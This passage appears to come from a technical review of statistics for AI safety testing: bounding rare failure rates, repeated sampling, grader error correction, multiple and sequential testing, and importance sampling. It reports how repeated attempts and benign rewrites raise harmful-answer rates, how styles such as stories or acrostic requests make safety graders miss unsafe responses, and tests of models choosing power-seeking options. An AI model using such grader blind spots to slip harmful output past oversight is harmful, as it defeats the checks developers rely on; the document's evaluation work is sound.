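Three populations of prompts can each have an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000. In the first, every prompt fails at that rate. In the second, only 1 prompt in 1,000 can fail, and it does so on 10% of attempts, which makes ρ about 0.1. In the third, 1 prompt in 10,000 always fails and the rest never do. The table shows the chance that 30,000 draws contain at least one failure.

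| Design | Every prompt fails 1 time in 10,000 | 1 prompt in 1,000 fails 10% of the time | 1 prompt in 10,000 always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 3,000 prompts, 10 answers each | 95% | 86% | 26% |
| 300 prompts, 100 answers each | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 30 prompts, 1,000 answers each | 95% | 3% | 0.3% |

With 300 prompts, the developer will almost certainly find a failure that any prompt can trigger, but will almost certainly miss one that depends on a rare prompt, because the sample probably doesn't include that prompt. Only the design that uses a new prompt for every draw works equally well in all three populations.

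The chance of a clean sample always lies between two limits:

(1 − p)^n ≤ P(no failures) ≤ (1 − p)^J

The upper limit holds because a prompt can't be more likely to pass m times than to pass once. A developer who knows nothing about ρ should therefore count prompts rather than answers when computing a bound. If 300 prompts produce 30,000 answers without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 100 on the failure rate. Counting answers would give a bound of 1 in 10,000, but this assumes that all prompts are about equally likely to produce a failure.

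If ρ is known, putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula gives a reasonable approximation of the chance of finding a failure. For 3,000 prompts with ten answers each and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 15,800, and the formula gives a 79% chance, compared with the true figure of 86% in the table. Kaur calls this substitution a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, which draws each prompt's failure probability from a beta distribution.

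Another common method is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, draws whole clusters, each containing all the answers to one prompt. This works when the data contain a fair number of failures. If they contain none, every bootstrap sample also contains none, and the estimated uncertainty is zero.

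### Dividing the budget

Suppose preparing a prompt costs c_prompt, and sampling and grading one answer costs c_answer. The total cost is J × (c_prompt + m × c_answer). Multiplying this by the variance removes J, and the product is smallest when

m = √[(c_prompt / c_answer) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

Prompts taken from the developer's own logs cost almost nothing to prepare, so the formula gives a value below 1 and the developer should sample one answer per prompt. If each prompt is an agent task that costs as much to build as 50 answers cost to sample and grade, and ρ is 0.1, the best number is about 21 answers per task. This gives the same precision as one answer per task for about a fifth of the money. Anything from 10 to 45 answers per task costs at most 13% more than the best choice, so a rough guess at ρ is good enough.

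This formula is for estimating a rate. When the developer wants a guaranteed bound on the rate from a sample in which the behaviour never appears, the number of prompts still limits how tight that bound can be, however easy it is to sample more answers per prompt.

A pilot study can estimate ρ. The obvious method is to sample several answers to each prompt, compute each prompt's failure share and measure how much the shares vary. But these shares would differ by chance even if every prompt were equally risky, so this overstates ρ. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid the problem by fitting a beta-binomial model directly to the counts. If prompt i fails k_i times in m attempts, they choose the parameters α and β that maximise

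Σ ln [Beta(k_i + α, m − k_i + β) / Beta(α, β)]

where Beta is the beta function, a standard mathematical function that most software includes. From the fitted values, ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). In simulations with 159 prompts and an average success rate for attacks of about 9%, ten answers per prompt gave much better estimates than five, and 50 were nearly as good as 1,000.

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a pilot of that size would be useless, because 159 prompts with 50 answers each would produce only 0.8 failures on average. Another kind of pilot needs fewer answers, because ρ is the chance that a prompt that failed once will fail again. If earlier tests drew one answer per prompt from ordinary traffic and found some failures, the developer can rerun the failing prompts, say 100 times each. The average share of failures in the reruns estimates ρ.

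The developer in the invented example has no failing prompts to rerun, because the old version never made a false claim. Even if there were some, the update might introduce a failure confined to a few unusual prompts. The cautious choice is to assume that ρ could be close to 1 and draw a new prompt every time.

Repeated answers are more useful when both versions get the same prompts. B is then the variance of the difference between the two versions' failure probabilities, which is small if both versions tend to fail on the same prompts. Wang compared many pairs of models on capability benchmarks and found that prediction noise (from sampling answers) usually exceeded data noise (from sampling prompts). On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect a difference of about 11 percentage points. Using the same problems for both models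 and averaging over many answers reduces this to 2 to 4 points. The benchmark has a fixed number of problems, so extra answers are the only way to get more data from it.

Collecting more answers per prompt can also reduce the number of prompts needed to detect a change in rare failures. In the earlier example of an update that raises the failure rate on 1 in 1,000 prompts from 10% to 20%, a paired test with one answer per version needs about 161,000 prompts. With ten answers per version, it needs about 21,600 prompts and 216,000 answers from each version. That is 87% fewer prompts but 35% more answers, which is worthwhile if prompts are hard to obtain. If the new version instead always fails on certain prompts that the old one always passed, extra answers to each prompt add no information.

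### What happens when a model gets the same request many times

Sampling one request thousands of times measures what a persistent user could obtain, not the failure rate in ordinary use. When Angell and colleagues sampled this way, the share of requests for which Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer rose from 1.6% with a single answer to the 74.0% described earlier. For Phi-4, another of their small models, it rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

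The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more requests after 1,000 samples per request. Feng, Liu and colleagues saw a similar reversal between two methods of attacking GPT-4.1-mini. One method was less successful than the other on the first attempt but more successful after 15 attempts.

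The number of samples per prompt can change which version looks worse. Suppose version A always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others, while version B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each time it answers any prompt. With one answer per prompt, A fails ten times as often as B on average. With 1,000 answers per prompt, A still fails on only 1% of prompts, but B fails at least once on about 63%. A is therefore worse for users who ask once, and B is worse if attackers can keep trying. A developer has to decide which kind of use the test should represent before comparing the versions.

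Feng, Liu and colleagues use their beta-binomial fit to predict how the attack success rate rises with repeated attempts. For large N, the share of requests for which all N attempts fail is roughly proportional to N^(−α), so with an α of 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut that share to about 40% of its previous value. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (1.25 in the paper's introduction), compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They warn that the fitted parameters describe one set of requests and may change with another.

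Rewording a request can matter more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, none meant to trick the tested models into complying. They then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each wording by importance sampling. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewrite. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

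Sampling Phi-4 10,000 times with the original wording would have only a 0.9% chance of producing a harmful answer. Sampling once with each of the 25 rewrites would have at least a 19% chance, with 1/400 as many samples. The 19% figure reflects the most extreme of the 25 rewrites, and direct sampling can't practically confirm probabilities as low as those for the original wording. However, when the researchers sampled directly with the rewrites that had the highest estimates, they did get harmful answers in fewer attempts.

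Rewrites of a question are not independent prompts, however. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to wording, divides the variation in results among the underlying question, its wording, and the repeated run. A developer with 300 questions and 25 wordings of each has 7,500 prompts but only 300 clusters. If a failure depends on the subject of the question, the rewrites are little better than repeated samples.

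### Confusing prompt rates with response rates

A test with several answers per prompt produces two failure rates, the share of responses that fail and the share of prompts with at least one failing response. Reports do not always make clear which one they give. Kaur discusses an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which described the model's evaluations. On 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases, or 1.2% of prompts (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%).

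But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Dividing four by 1,640 gives 0.24%, but this mixes a count of prompts with a count of responses. Kaur points out that the response rate can't be calculated because the card does not report how many responses were harmful. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the total. The card also notes that the model misbehaved in about half of the responses to one of the four prompts, so at least some failures were concentrated on one prompt.

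A comparison between versions can go wrong in the same way. Suppose each response fails with probability 1 in 10,000 on every prompt. A developer who samples five responses per prompt and counts prompts with any failure will count about 5 in every 10,000 prompts. If the developer then samples only one response per prompt from the next version, the failure rate per response could rise fivefold and the measured result would look unchanged.

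### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues try to learn about prompts too rare to appear in a test. They measure each test prompt's failure probability, even when it is far too small for a failure to show up in testing, and extrapolate from the riskiest test prompts to the riskiest prompt a deployed model is likely to receive.

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. It is roughly the highest probability to expect among n prompts. Probabilities can't go above 1, which makes them awkward to extrapolate, so the researchers convert each one to a score:

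ψ = −ln(−ln p_i)

The score rises with p_i and has no upper or lower limit. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, says that under fairly general conditions the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the type called a Gumbel distribution. With location μ and scale s, the chance that a Gumbel variable exceeds x is

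1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/s)) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/s) for large x

The logarithm of this chance falls in a straight line as x rises. So if S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, then among the riskiest prompts

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds, −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints this with the sign of b reversed.) Converted back to probabilities, −ln Q(n) is proportional to n^(1/a), which is a power law.

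To make a forecast, the researchers fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In an invented example with 1,000 test prompts, one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above about 1 in 9 million, so −ln Q is 16. One prompt in 1,000 has a failure probability above about 1 in 160,000, so −ln Q is 12. Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln Q by 0.75. The forecast is 9 for 10,000 prompts and 6.75 for 100,000, or failure probabilities of about 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 850. No prompt in the test would be likely to fail even after thousands of attempts, but the worst of 100,000 would fail fairly often.

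The choice of a Gumbel distribution rests partly on an analogy with language model training, in which the logarithm of the average error falls steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training. Jones and colleagues suggest that searching more prompts for the worst one is a similar kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but whether it works has to be tested.

Their main experiments covered instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model generated 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers measured the probability that the answer would be a particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability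 86% of the time. Across all settings, forecasts were this close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

The average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Many of those errors may not matter, since the plotted probabilities go down to 10^−40, but a developer can't assume a bad forecast will be only slightly wrong.

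The researchers also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries and checking for a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, probably in part because this experiment could only measure fairly large probabilities. In another experiment, they varied the system prompt and measured how often a model chose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned option in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.12 for the simpler method. A forecast would be most useful when no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above one half, and in those cases the errors were closer, at 0.14 against 0.18.

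Extrapolation uses only the ten highest-scoring prompts, so one unusual prompt can change the slope of the line. It can also fail because the test contains no example of the prompts that cause the worst failures. If 1 prompt in 10,000 triggers a failure for a reason that doesn't affect the others, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the ten highest scores would carry no information about them. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users' prompts change after the evaluation, and their forecasts covered at most about three orders of magnitude. They suggest that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far out.

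Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast with their rewritten requests. They used 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to predict the chance that at least one rewrite in an unseen set would exceed a given failure probability, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewrites at random, so most of the unseen ones had close relatives in that 30%, and the result doesn't show that the forecast works for new subjects.

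Neither method suits the developer's test for false claims about tools very well. A false claim can be worded in many different ways, so the developer can't calculate the probability of just one sentence, and repeated sampling measures each prompt's failure rate too coarsely. If every prompt fails at 1 in 10,000 and the developer samples 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, about ten prompts will show one failure each. Those prompts will appear to fail at 1 in 100, a hundred times the true rate, and the line fitted to these rates will describe noise. Even a good forecast is usually accurate only to within a factor of ten, so comparing forecasts for two versions would not reveal a doubling. Forecasting is better suited to identifying behaviours that are absent from the test but may appear at scale.

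### Sampling high-risk prompts more often

If the developer knows which conversations are risky, it can sample more of them and then correct for having done so. This is called stratified sampling. The developer divides ordinary traffic into groups (strata), using only features known before the model answers. If group h makes up a share w_h of traffic and has an observed failure rate f_h, the estimate of the overall rate is

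Σ w_h × f_h

Suppose that 1% of conversations happen while one of the assistant's tools is broken, and that all false claims occur in those conversations. If the overall rate of false claims rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the rate within that group rises from 1% to 2%. Detecting the increase takes about 1,800 conversations per version from that group, instead of 185,000 from ordinary traffic.

The saving shrinks quickly if some failures happen outside the outage group. The best design for estimating a rate samples each group in proportion to w_h × √[f_h × (1 − f_h)], where w_h is the group's share of traffic and f_h is its true or guessed failure rate. Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934. If the outage group produces 90% of the failures, it should get about 23% of the sample, and the developer needs a sixth as many conversations as with random sampling. The other 10% of failures limit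 the saving because they are spread over 99% of the traffic.

Stratification doesn't reduce the number of conversations needed for a guaranteed bound unless the developer has independent reason to believe the rest of the traffic is safe. An overall rate of 1 in 10,000 could come entirely from the outage group, whose own rate would then be 1%. Ruling that out takes 299 clean conversations. But the overall rate could also come entirely from the other 99% of traffic, and ruling that out takes 29,657 clean conversations. The total is 29,956, the same as for a simple random sample.

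A clean result is also weak evidence about real traffic if the test prompts don't resemble it. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within a set were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how close the test prompts are to real attacks. Reweighting can't fix this kind of gap, because the developer has no observed failure rate for a group it never sampled.

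The weights can also be wrong. If the developer assumes that tools are out of order in 1% of conversations and the true share is 2%, the estimate of the failures from that group is half what it should be. A few failures in a lightly sampled group can also dominate the result. With 30,000 conversations divided by Neyman's rule, a single failure outside the outage group adds about 30 times as much to the estimated overall rate as one inside it. Because failures carry different weights, the developer can't pool them and apply the Clopper-Pearson bound. A simple alternative for two groups is to compute a 97.5% upper bound for each, multiply each bound by its group's traffic share, and add the results, which gives at least 95% confidence overall.

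In a regression test, groups chosen from past failures reflect the old version's weaknesses, but the update may fail elsewhere, for example by claiming to have opened a file when every tool is working. Moving most of the sample to these groups therefore increases the power to detect a worsening of the old problem but reduces the power to detect a new one. A developer can limit this loss by keeping a random sample of ordinary traffic large enough to support the bound it needs, and testing the high-risk conversations in addition.

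## Correcting for grader errors, many behaviours and repeated tests

The sample sizes so far assume that the grader never makes a mistake, and that the developer tests one behaviour of one update and looks at the results once. Few real tests meet all of these conditions.

### What grader errors do to the measured rate

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of failures that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of safe outputs that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the share of all outputs that the grader flags is

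flag rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

When failures are rare, most of the grader's flags can be mistakes. Suppose the updated assistant makes a false claim about a tool in 1 in 10,000 conversations, and the grader catches every one but also flags 0.1% of safe conversations. In 30,000 conversations, the developer should expect 3 failures and 30 false flags. Even if the update never failed, the grader would almost certainly flag some conversations.

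The developer can correct this by having people read only the flagged conversations, about 33 rather than all 30,000, and discard the false flags. Review also greatly reduces the number of conversations needed to compare versions. With this grader, using raw flags to detect a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 1.4 million conversations per version, because the false flags add noise. After review it takes 185,000, the same as with a perfect grader.

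Reviewing flags doesn't recover the failures that the grader missed. If sensitivity is 70%, confirmed failures occur at a rate of only 0.7 × p. A sample of 29,956 conversations with no confirmed failure then shows that 0.7 × p is below 1 in 10,000, so p could be as high as 1.4 in 10,000. Lowering the bound on p to 1 in 10,000 takes about 42,800 conversations. Reading unflagged conversations at random is a slow way to find missed failures. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, people would have to read about 33,000 of them, on average, to find one.

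### How accurate model graders are on safety labels

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compares a GPT-5 grader with human labels on 1,250 responses, each judged for four categories of harm, giving 5,000 verdicts. People judged 146 of these harmful. The grader missed 76 of the 146 and wrongly flagged 233 of the other 4,854, for a sensitivity of 48% and a false-positive rate of 4.8%. The same grader caught 92% of harmful prompts, so responses seem harder to grade. Two-thirds of the harmful responses were at the lowest of three severity levels, so many of the misses may be borderline cases.

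Other graders err mostly in the opposite direction. In a human check of 500 answers from models that accept audio, *SARSteer* (2025) found that the grader missed only 3 of 186 unsafe answers but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and continued with related but harmless material, such as advice on prevention. The balance of errors also depends on the wording of the grader's instructions. For one grader in *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, misses outnumbered false flags by about twenty to one with one set of instructions and by about five to one when the instructions included examples.

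Published error rates can also use the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7% for its grader, but both are shares of all 270 responses in the check. The paper's other figures imply that the grader missed about 13% of the harmful responses, which is the share that determines sensitivity, and flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

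At a false-positive rate of 4.8%, a grader would wrongly flag about 1,440 of 30,000 sampled conversations, which reviewers would then have to read. The rate in ordinary traffic is probably lower, because these studies used prompts about harmful subjects, where a safe answer is easier to mistake for an unsafe one. False claims about tools should also be easier to grade than hate speech, since a program can check whether the log contains the tool call.

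### How a grader can invent or hide a regression

If the grader had the same error rates on both versions, the difference in flag rates would be (s − f) times the true difference, so it would have the right sign. But an update can change how often the grader is wrong. Suppose neither version ever makes a false claim, but the new one describes its tools in a way that raises the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.12%. The flag rate rises by 2 in 10,000, twice the tolerable rate. With 340,000 conversations per version, comparing raw flags would wrongly indicate a regression 80% of the time.

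Human review of the flags removes this error but doesn't correct for a change in sensitivity. If the true failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 while sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%, reviewers confirm 0.9 failures per 10,000 conversations from each version and see no regression.

Changes of this size do occur. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in different styles. People gave the rewritten responses almost the same labels as the originals. But when the responses read like stories, a widely used grader from the HarmBench project missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. WildGuard, which had been the most accurate grader, missed 12%, up from 2%. With 50 harmful responses, these are changes of 12 and 5 verdicts. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that a hate-speech grader disagreed with human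 labels in 13.6% of cases, and that the rate depended on which model had written the text.

Graders may also miss the largest share of failures on the types of prompt that cause the most failures. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety graders on responses to Chinese questions rewritten in various ways. When the rewritten questions asked for an acrostic, the graders caught between 0.67% and 13.81% of the unsafe responses. Acrostic requests were also one of the two types of rewriting that drew the most unsafe responses from the models. Models helped produce the reference labels, though experts audited samples of those labels.

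Adding more graders doesn't reliably correct grader errors, because graders can share weaknesses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four graders nearly always agreed with one another on some types of request but still contradicted the human labels. Their accuracy on attacked models was close to chance overall. That result doesn't apply to ordinary outputs, because people labelled only responses that another grader had flagged.

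Blinded grading removes some of these differences. The developer mixes conversations from both versions in random order, hides which version produced each one, and has the same grader judge them all with the same instructions. The people who check the grader should be blinded too, as in SARSteer, where annotators saw neither the model's identity nor the grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of invented product recommendations, reports that its labelling form showed the grader's verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with it. Reviewers who receive only flagged conversations can guess the verdict, so the developer should mix in some unflagged ones. Blinding can't stop a grader from reacting to a version's style, so the developer still has to measure the grader's errors on each version.

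### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the developer knows s and f, it can solve the flag-rate equation for the true rate:

p = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders. In practice, the developer has to estimate s and f from conversations that both people and the grader have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty of those estimates in the confidence interval. With n graded conversations, m_fail human-labelled failures and m_safe human-labelled safe conversations, the variance of the corrected rate is about

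[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m_safe + p² × s(1 − s)/m_fail] / (s − f)²

where r is the flag rate. For rare failures the term with f dominates. With an f of 0.1%, holding that term's contribution to a standard error of 0.5 in 10,000 takes about 400,000 human-labelled safe conversations, more than the test itself needs. With too few labels the correction can even give impossible results. The study of product recommendations had only three labelled examples from which to estimate f for one catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates there came out below zero.

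In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) build the correction into a test of whether the failure rate is below a tolerable rate α. They convert α into a tolerable flag rate, f + (s − f) × α, where s is the share of failures the grader catches and f is its false-positive rate, and lower it to allow for the uncertainty in s and f. Their main illustration uses an α of 25% and 100 human labels. They claim to control the test's error at finite sample sizes, but their theorem includes an extra error that vanishes only as the samples grow, and they acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for rare failures. Under their condition, a grader that catches every failure improves on the human labels alone only if its false-positive rate is below roughly the true failure rate. If the update fails in 1 in 50,000 conversations, that grader can wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 50,000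 safe ones.

When comparing versions, measuring the grader's errors once and using them for both is reliable only if those errors depend on whether an answer is good, and not on which model wrote it. Lee and colleagues show that, under this condition, the correction still works when the share of good answers changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested shared error rates on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it even further behind, by 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. Separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead, which contains the true difference but is too wide to be useful. The example is extreme because this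 grader was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, but shared error rates also produced a false difference on mathematics questions, where the models were practically equal.

For rare harms, reviewing every flag is therefore better than correcting for false flags afterwards. The developer must still estimate the grader's sensitivity, which it can do with known failures. In the example, it could take real conversations in which the assistant ran a tool and delete the call from the log, so that the assistant's claim to have run the tool becomes false. If it mixes 200 such conversations in with the others and the grader catches 140, the estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 97.5% lower confidence bound of about 63%. A clean sample of 29,956 gives a 97.5% upper bound of 1.23 in 10,000 on the rate of failures the grader can catch. Dividing by 0.63 gives an upper bound of 1.95 in 10,000 on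 the true rate. Each of the two bounds is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the result holds with at least 95% confidence.

Lowering that result to 1 in 10,000 takes about 58,400 clean conversations. Splitting the 5% unevenly, with 1% for the sensitivity and 4% for the clean sample, reduces this to about 52,000.

The estimate applies only to failures like those in the check. An updated assistant might make vaguer false claims that the grader catches less often. Kaur recommends testing a positive control, a model already known to have the harmful behaviour, to measure how often the whole procedure detects it. According to the preprint, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate.

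### Testing many behaviours at once

A developer usually tests for many harmful behaviours, and it can use the same conversations for all of them if a grader checks each conversation for each behaviour. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that its upper bounds on 100 failure rates are all correct. It can allow each bound a 0.05% chance of error. The chance that any bound is wrong is then at most 5%, even if the behaviours are related. The zero-failure formula then uses 0.0005 in place of 0.05.

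| Behaviours | Clean conversations for joint 95% bounds of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29,956 |
| 10 | about 53,000 |
| 100 | about 76,000 |
| 1,000 | about 99,000 |

Testing for 100 behaviours takes only about two and a half times as many conversations as testing for one, although the grading and review per conversation grow in proportion to the number of behaviours. If each grader has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, grading 76,000 conversations for all 100 behaviours would produce about 7,600 false flags.

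The developer doesn't need joint bounds if it releases the update only when all 100 behaviours pass. An update with an unacceptable behaviour can be released only if that behaviour passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Joint bounds are for claims about individual behaviours, such as a list of those that passed when others failed. If all 100 were exactly at the tolerable rate, about five would pass an uncorrected test by luck, and every entry on the list would be an error.

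Requiring every behaviour to pass makes good updates more likely to fail. If each of the 100 behaviours occurs in 1 in 50,000 conversations, a sample of 29,956 contains about 60 failures in total, and the update will almost certainly fail a test that allows none. Allowing up to nine failures of each kind in about 157,000 conversations keeps the 5% limit for each behaviour and lets this update pass about 86% of the time, if the behaviours occur independently.

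A search for regressions needs the opposite correction. If the developer compares two versions on 100 unchanged behaviours, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99% if the comparisons are independent. Cutting each chance to 0.05% lowers the overall chance to about 5% but makes real regressions harder to detect. With samples of equal size and no failures from the old version, the developer would need 11 failures from the new version instead of 5. At 67,000 conversations per version, power against a new failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would drop from 80% to 8%. If missing a regression is worse than a false alarm, it is better to keep the 5% threshold and use new conversations to repeat each comparison that raises an alarm.

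### Choosing among several candidates

Developers often train several candidate updates and release the best one. If a developer tests ten candidates at the 5% level, each on its own sample, and all have exactly the tolerable failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Testing each candidate at the 0.5% level brings that chance back to 5%, but requires about 53,000 clean conversations per candidate.

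The developer can do less sampling by using the first round only to choose a candidate, then testing that candidate on 29,956 new conversations. The result of the new test doesn't depend on how the developer chose the candidate. If the candidate fails, going back to the others raises the risk again.

Choosing the best result also makes the measured failure rate too low on average. If ten candidates each fail in 1 in 10,000 conversations and the developer samples 30,000 from each, the lowest failure count will average about 0.7, which gives an estimated rate of about 1 in 42,000, less than a quarter of the true rate. The same problem arises when a developer picks the grader that performs best. Feng, Shen and colleagues advise choosing the grader with different data from the labels used to estimate its error rates, or correcting for the number of graders tried.

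### Checking results before the sample is complete

A developer who watches results come in will be tempted to stop as soon as they look good. Extending a zero-failure test after one failure lets an update at the tolerable rate pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Extending it again after a second and a third failure raises this to about 11%. With no limit on extensions, such an update would almost certainly pass eventually.

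Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, allows a check after every conversation. The developer chooses an unacceptable rate, here 1 in 10,000, and a good rate, here 1 in 50,000. After n conversations with k failures, it computes how much more probable the results are at the good rate:

L = (1/5)^k × [(1 − 1/50,000) / (1 − 1/10,000)]^(n − k)

Each safe conversation raises L by about 0.008%, and each failure divides it by five. The developer releases the update once L reaches 20 and holds it back if L falls below 1/5. This gives a simple stopping rule:

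- Release after about 37,450 conversations without a failure, adding about 20,120 for each failure seen.
- Hold back the update if a second failure occurs within the first 20,120 conversations, a third within 40,240, and so on.

The threshold of 20 keeps the chance of error to at most 5%, however often the developer checks the results. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the expected value of L after the next conversation always equals its current value. L also starts at 1 and can't be negative, and Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a quantity has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the true failure rate is higher, the chance is even lower.

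In this example, the sequential test passes an update at the unacceptable rate about 4.5% of the time and an update at the good rate about 90% of the time. It takes about 51,700 conversations on average for the good update and 25,800 for the bad one. The closest fixed plan, which allows three failures in 77,540 conversations, passes the good update 93% of the time. Stopping that plan at the fourth failure would reduce its average for the bad update to about 39,300. The sequential test therefore uses about a third fewer conversations on average in both cases. However, a run with no failures takes 25% more conversations than the fixed zero-failure plan, and an unlucky run can last well beyond 100,000.

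A confidence sequence gives an upper bound on the failure rate after every conversation, with at least a 95% chance that all of the bounds are correct. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. One way to construct the sequence is to average the probability of the results over a range of failure rates, say from zero to 1 in 10,000, and divide this average by the probability of the results at each candidate rate. The sequence rules out a rate once its ratio reaches 20. The developer can stop at any time, for any reason, and report the current bound. The developer also doesn't have to guess what failure rate a good update would have.

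The table shows how many conversations each method needs to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, depending on the number of failures.

| Failures seen | Fixed plan | Sequential probability ratio test | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,960 | 37,450 | 45,100 |
| 1 | 47,440 | 57,560 | 68,500 |
| 2 | 62,960 | 77,680 | 88,500 |
| 3 | 77,540 | 97,800 | 106,900 |

Only in the last two columns can the developer move down a row whenever a failure appears.

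The same approach can detect a regression early. Suppose the developer samples the old and new versions in turn. If they are equally good, each failure is equally likely to come from either. The developer can start a ratio at 1, multiply it by 1.8 for each failure from the new version and by 0.2 for each from the old, and report a regression if it reaches 20. These factors compare a 90% chance that a failure comes from the new version with a 50% chance. If the old version never fails, the ratio reaches 20 at the sixth new failure. A fixed sample needs five, so checking after every conversation requires one more failure.

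## Importance sampling and extrapolation from less safe models

The tests so far count failures in the tested model's own outputs, so measuring behaviour that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of draws. A developer usually has other models that fail much more often, such as a copy from before safety training or one with its refusals disabled. Importance sampling draws outputs from such a model, called the proposal model, and corrects for the difference between the two models' output probabilities. In good conditions, a few hundred draws can replace several hundred thousand. If the proposal model fails in different ways from the tested model, the estimate can be badly wrong with no visible sign of the error.

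### The estimator and its variance

Let P_test(x) be the probability that the tested model produces output x, and P_prop(x) the probability that the proposal model does. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The weight of an output is

w(x) = P_test(x) / P_prop(x)

A model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the developer can compute the weight by running both models over the finished text. Both probabilities must reflect the temperature and other settings actually used. After n draws from the proposal model, the estimated failure rate is

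(1/n) × Σ w(x_i) × h(x_i)

Averaged over many runs, this gives the true rate p, because the proposal model's probabilities cancel:

Σ P_prop(x) × w(x) × h(x) = Σ P_test(x) × h(x) = p

This requires the proposal model to give some probability to every failure that the tested model can produce. The same cancellation gives the variance of the estimate:

(p × w̄ − p²) / n

where w̄ is the average weight of the tested model's own failures. Dividing by p² and taking the square root gives the standard error relative to p:

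√[(w̄/p − 1) / n]

In direct sampling every weight is 1, so a w̄ of 0.01 cuts the number of draws needed to about a hundredth. The quantity w̄/p − 1 is the chi-squared divergence between the tested model's failures and the proposal model's outputs. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews how the sample size needed for importance sampling depends on this kind of divergence.

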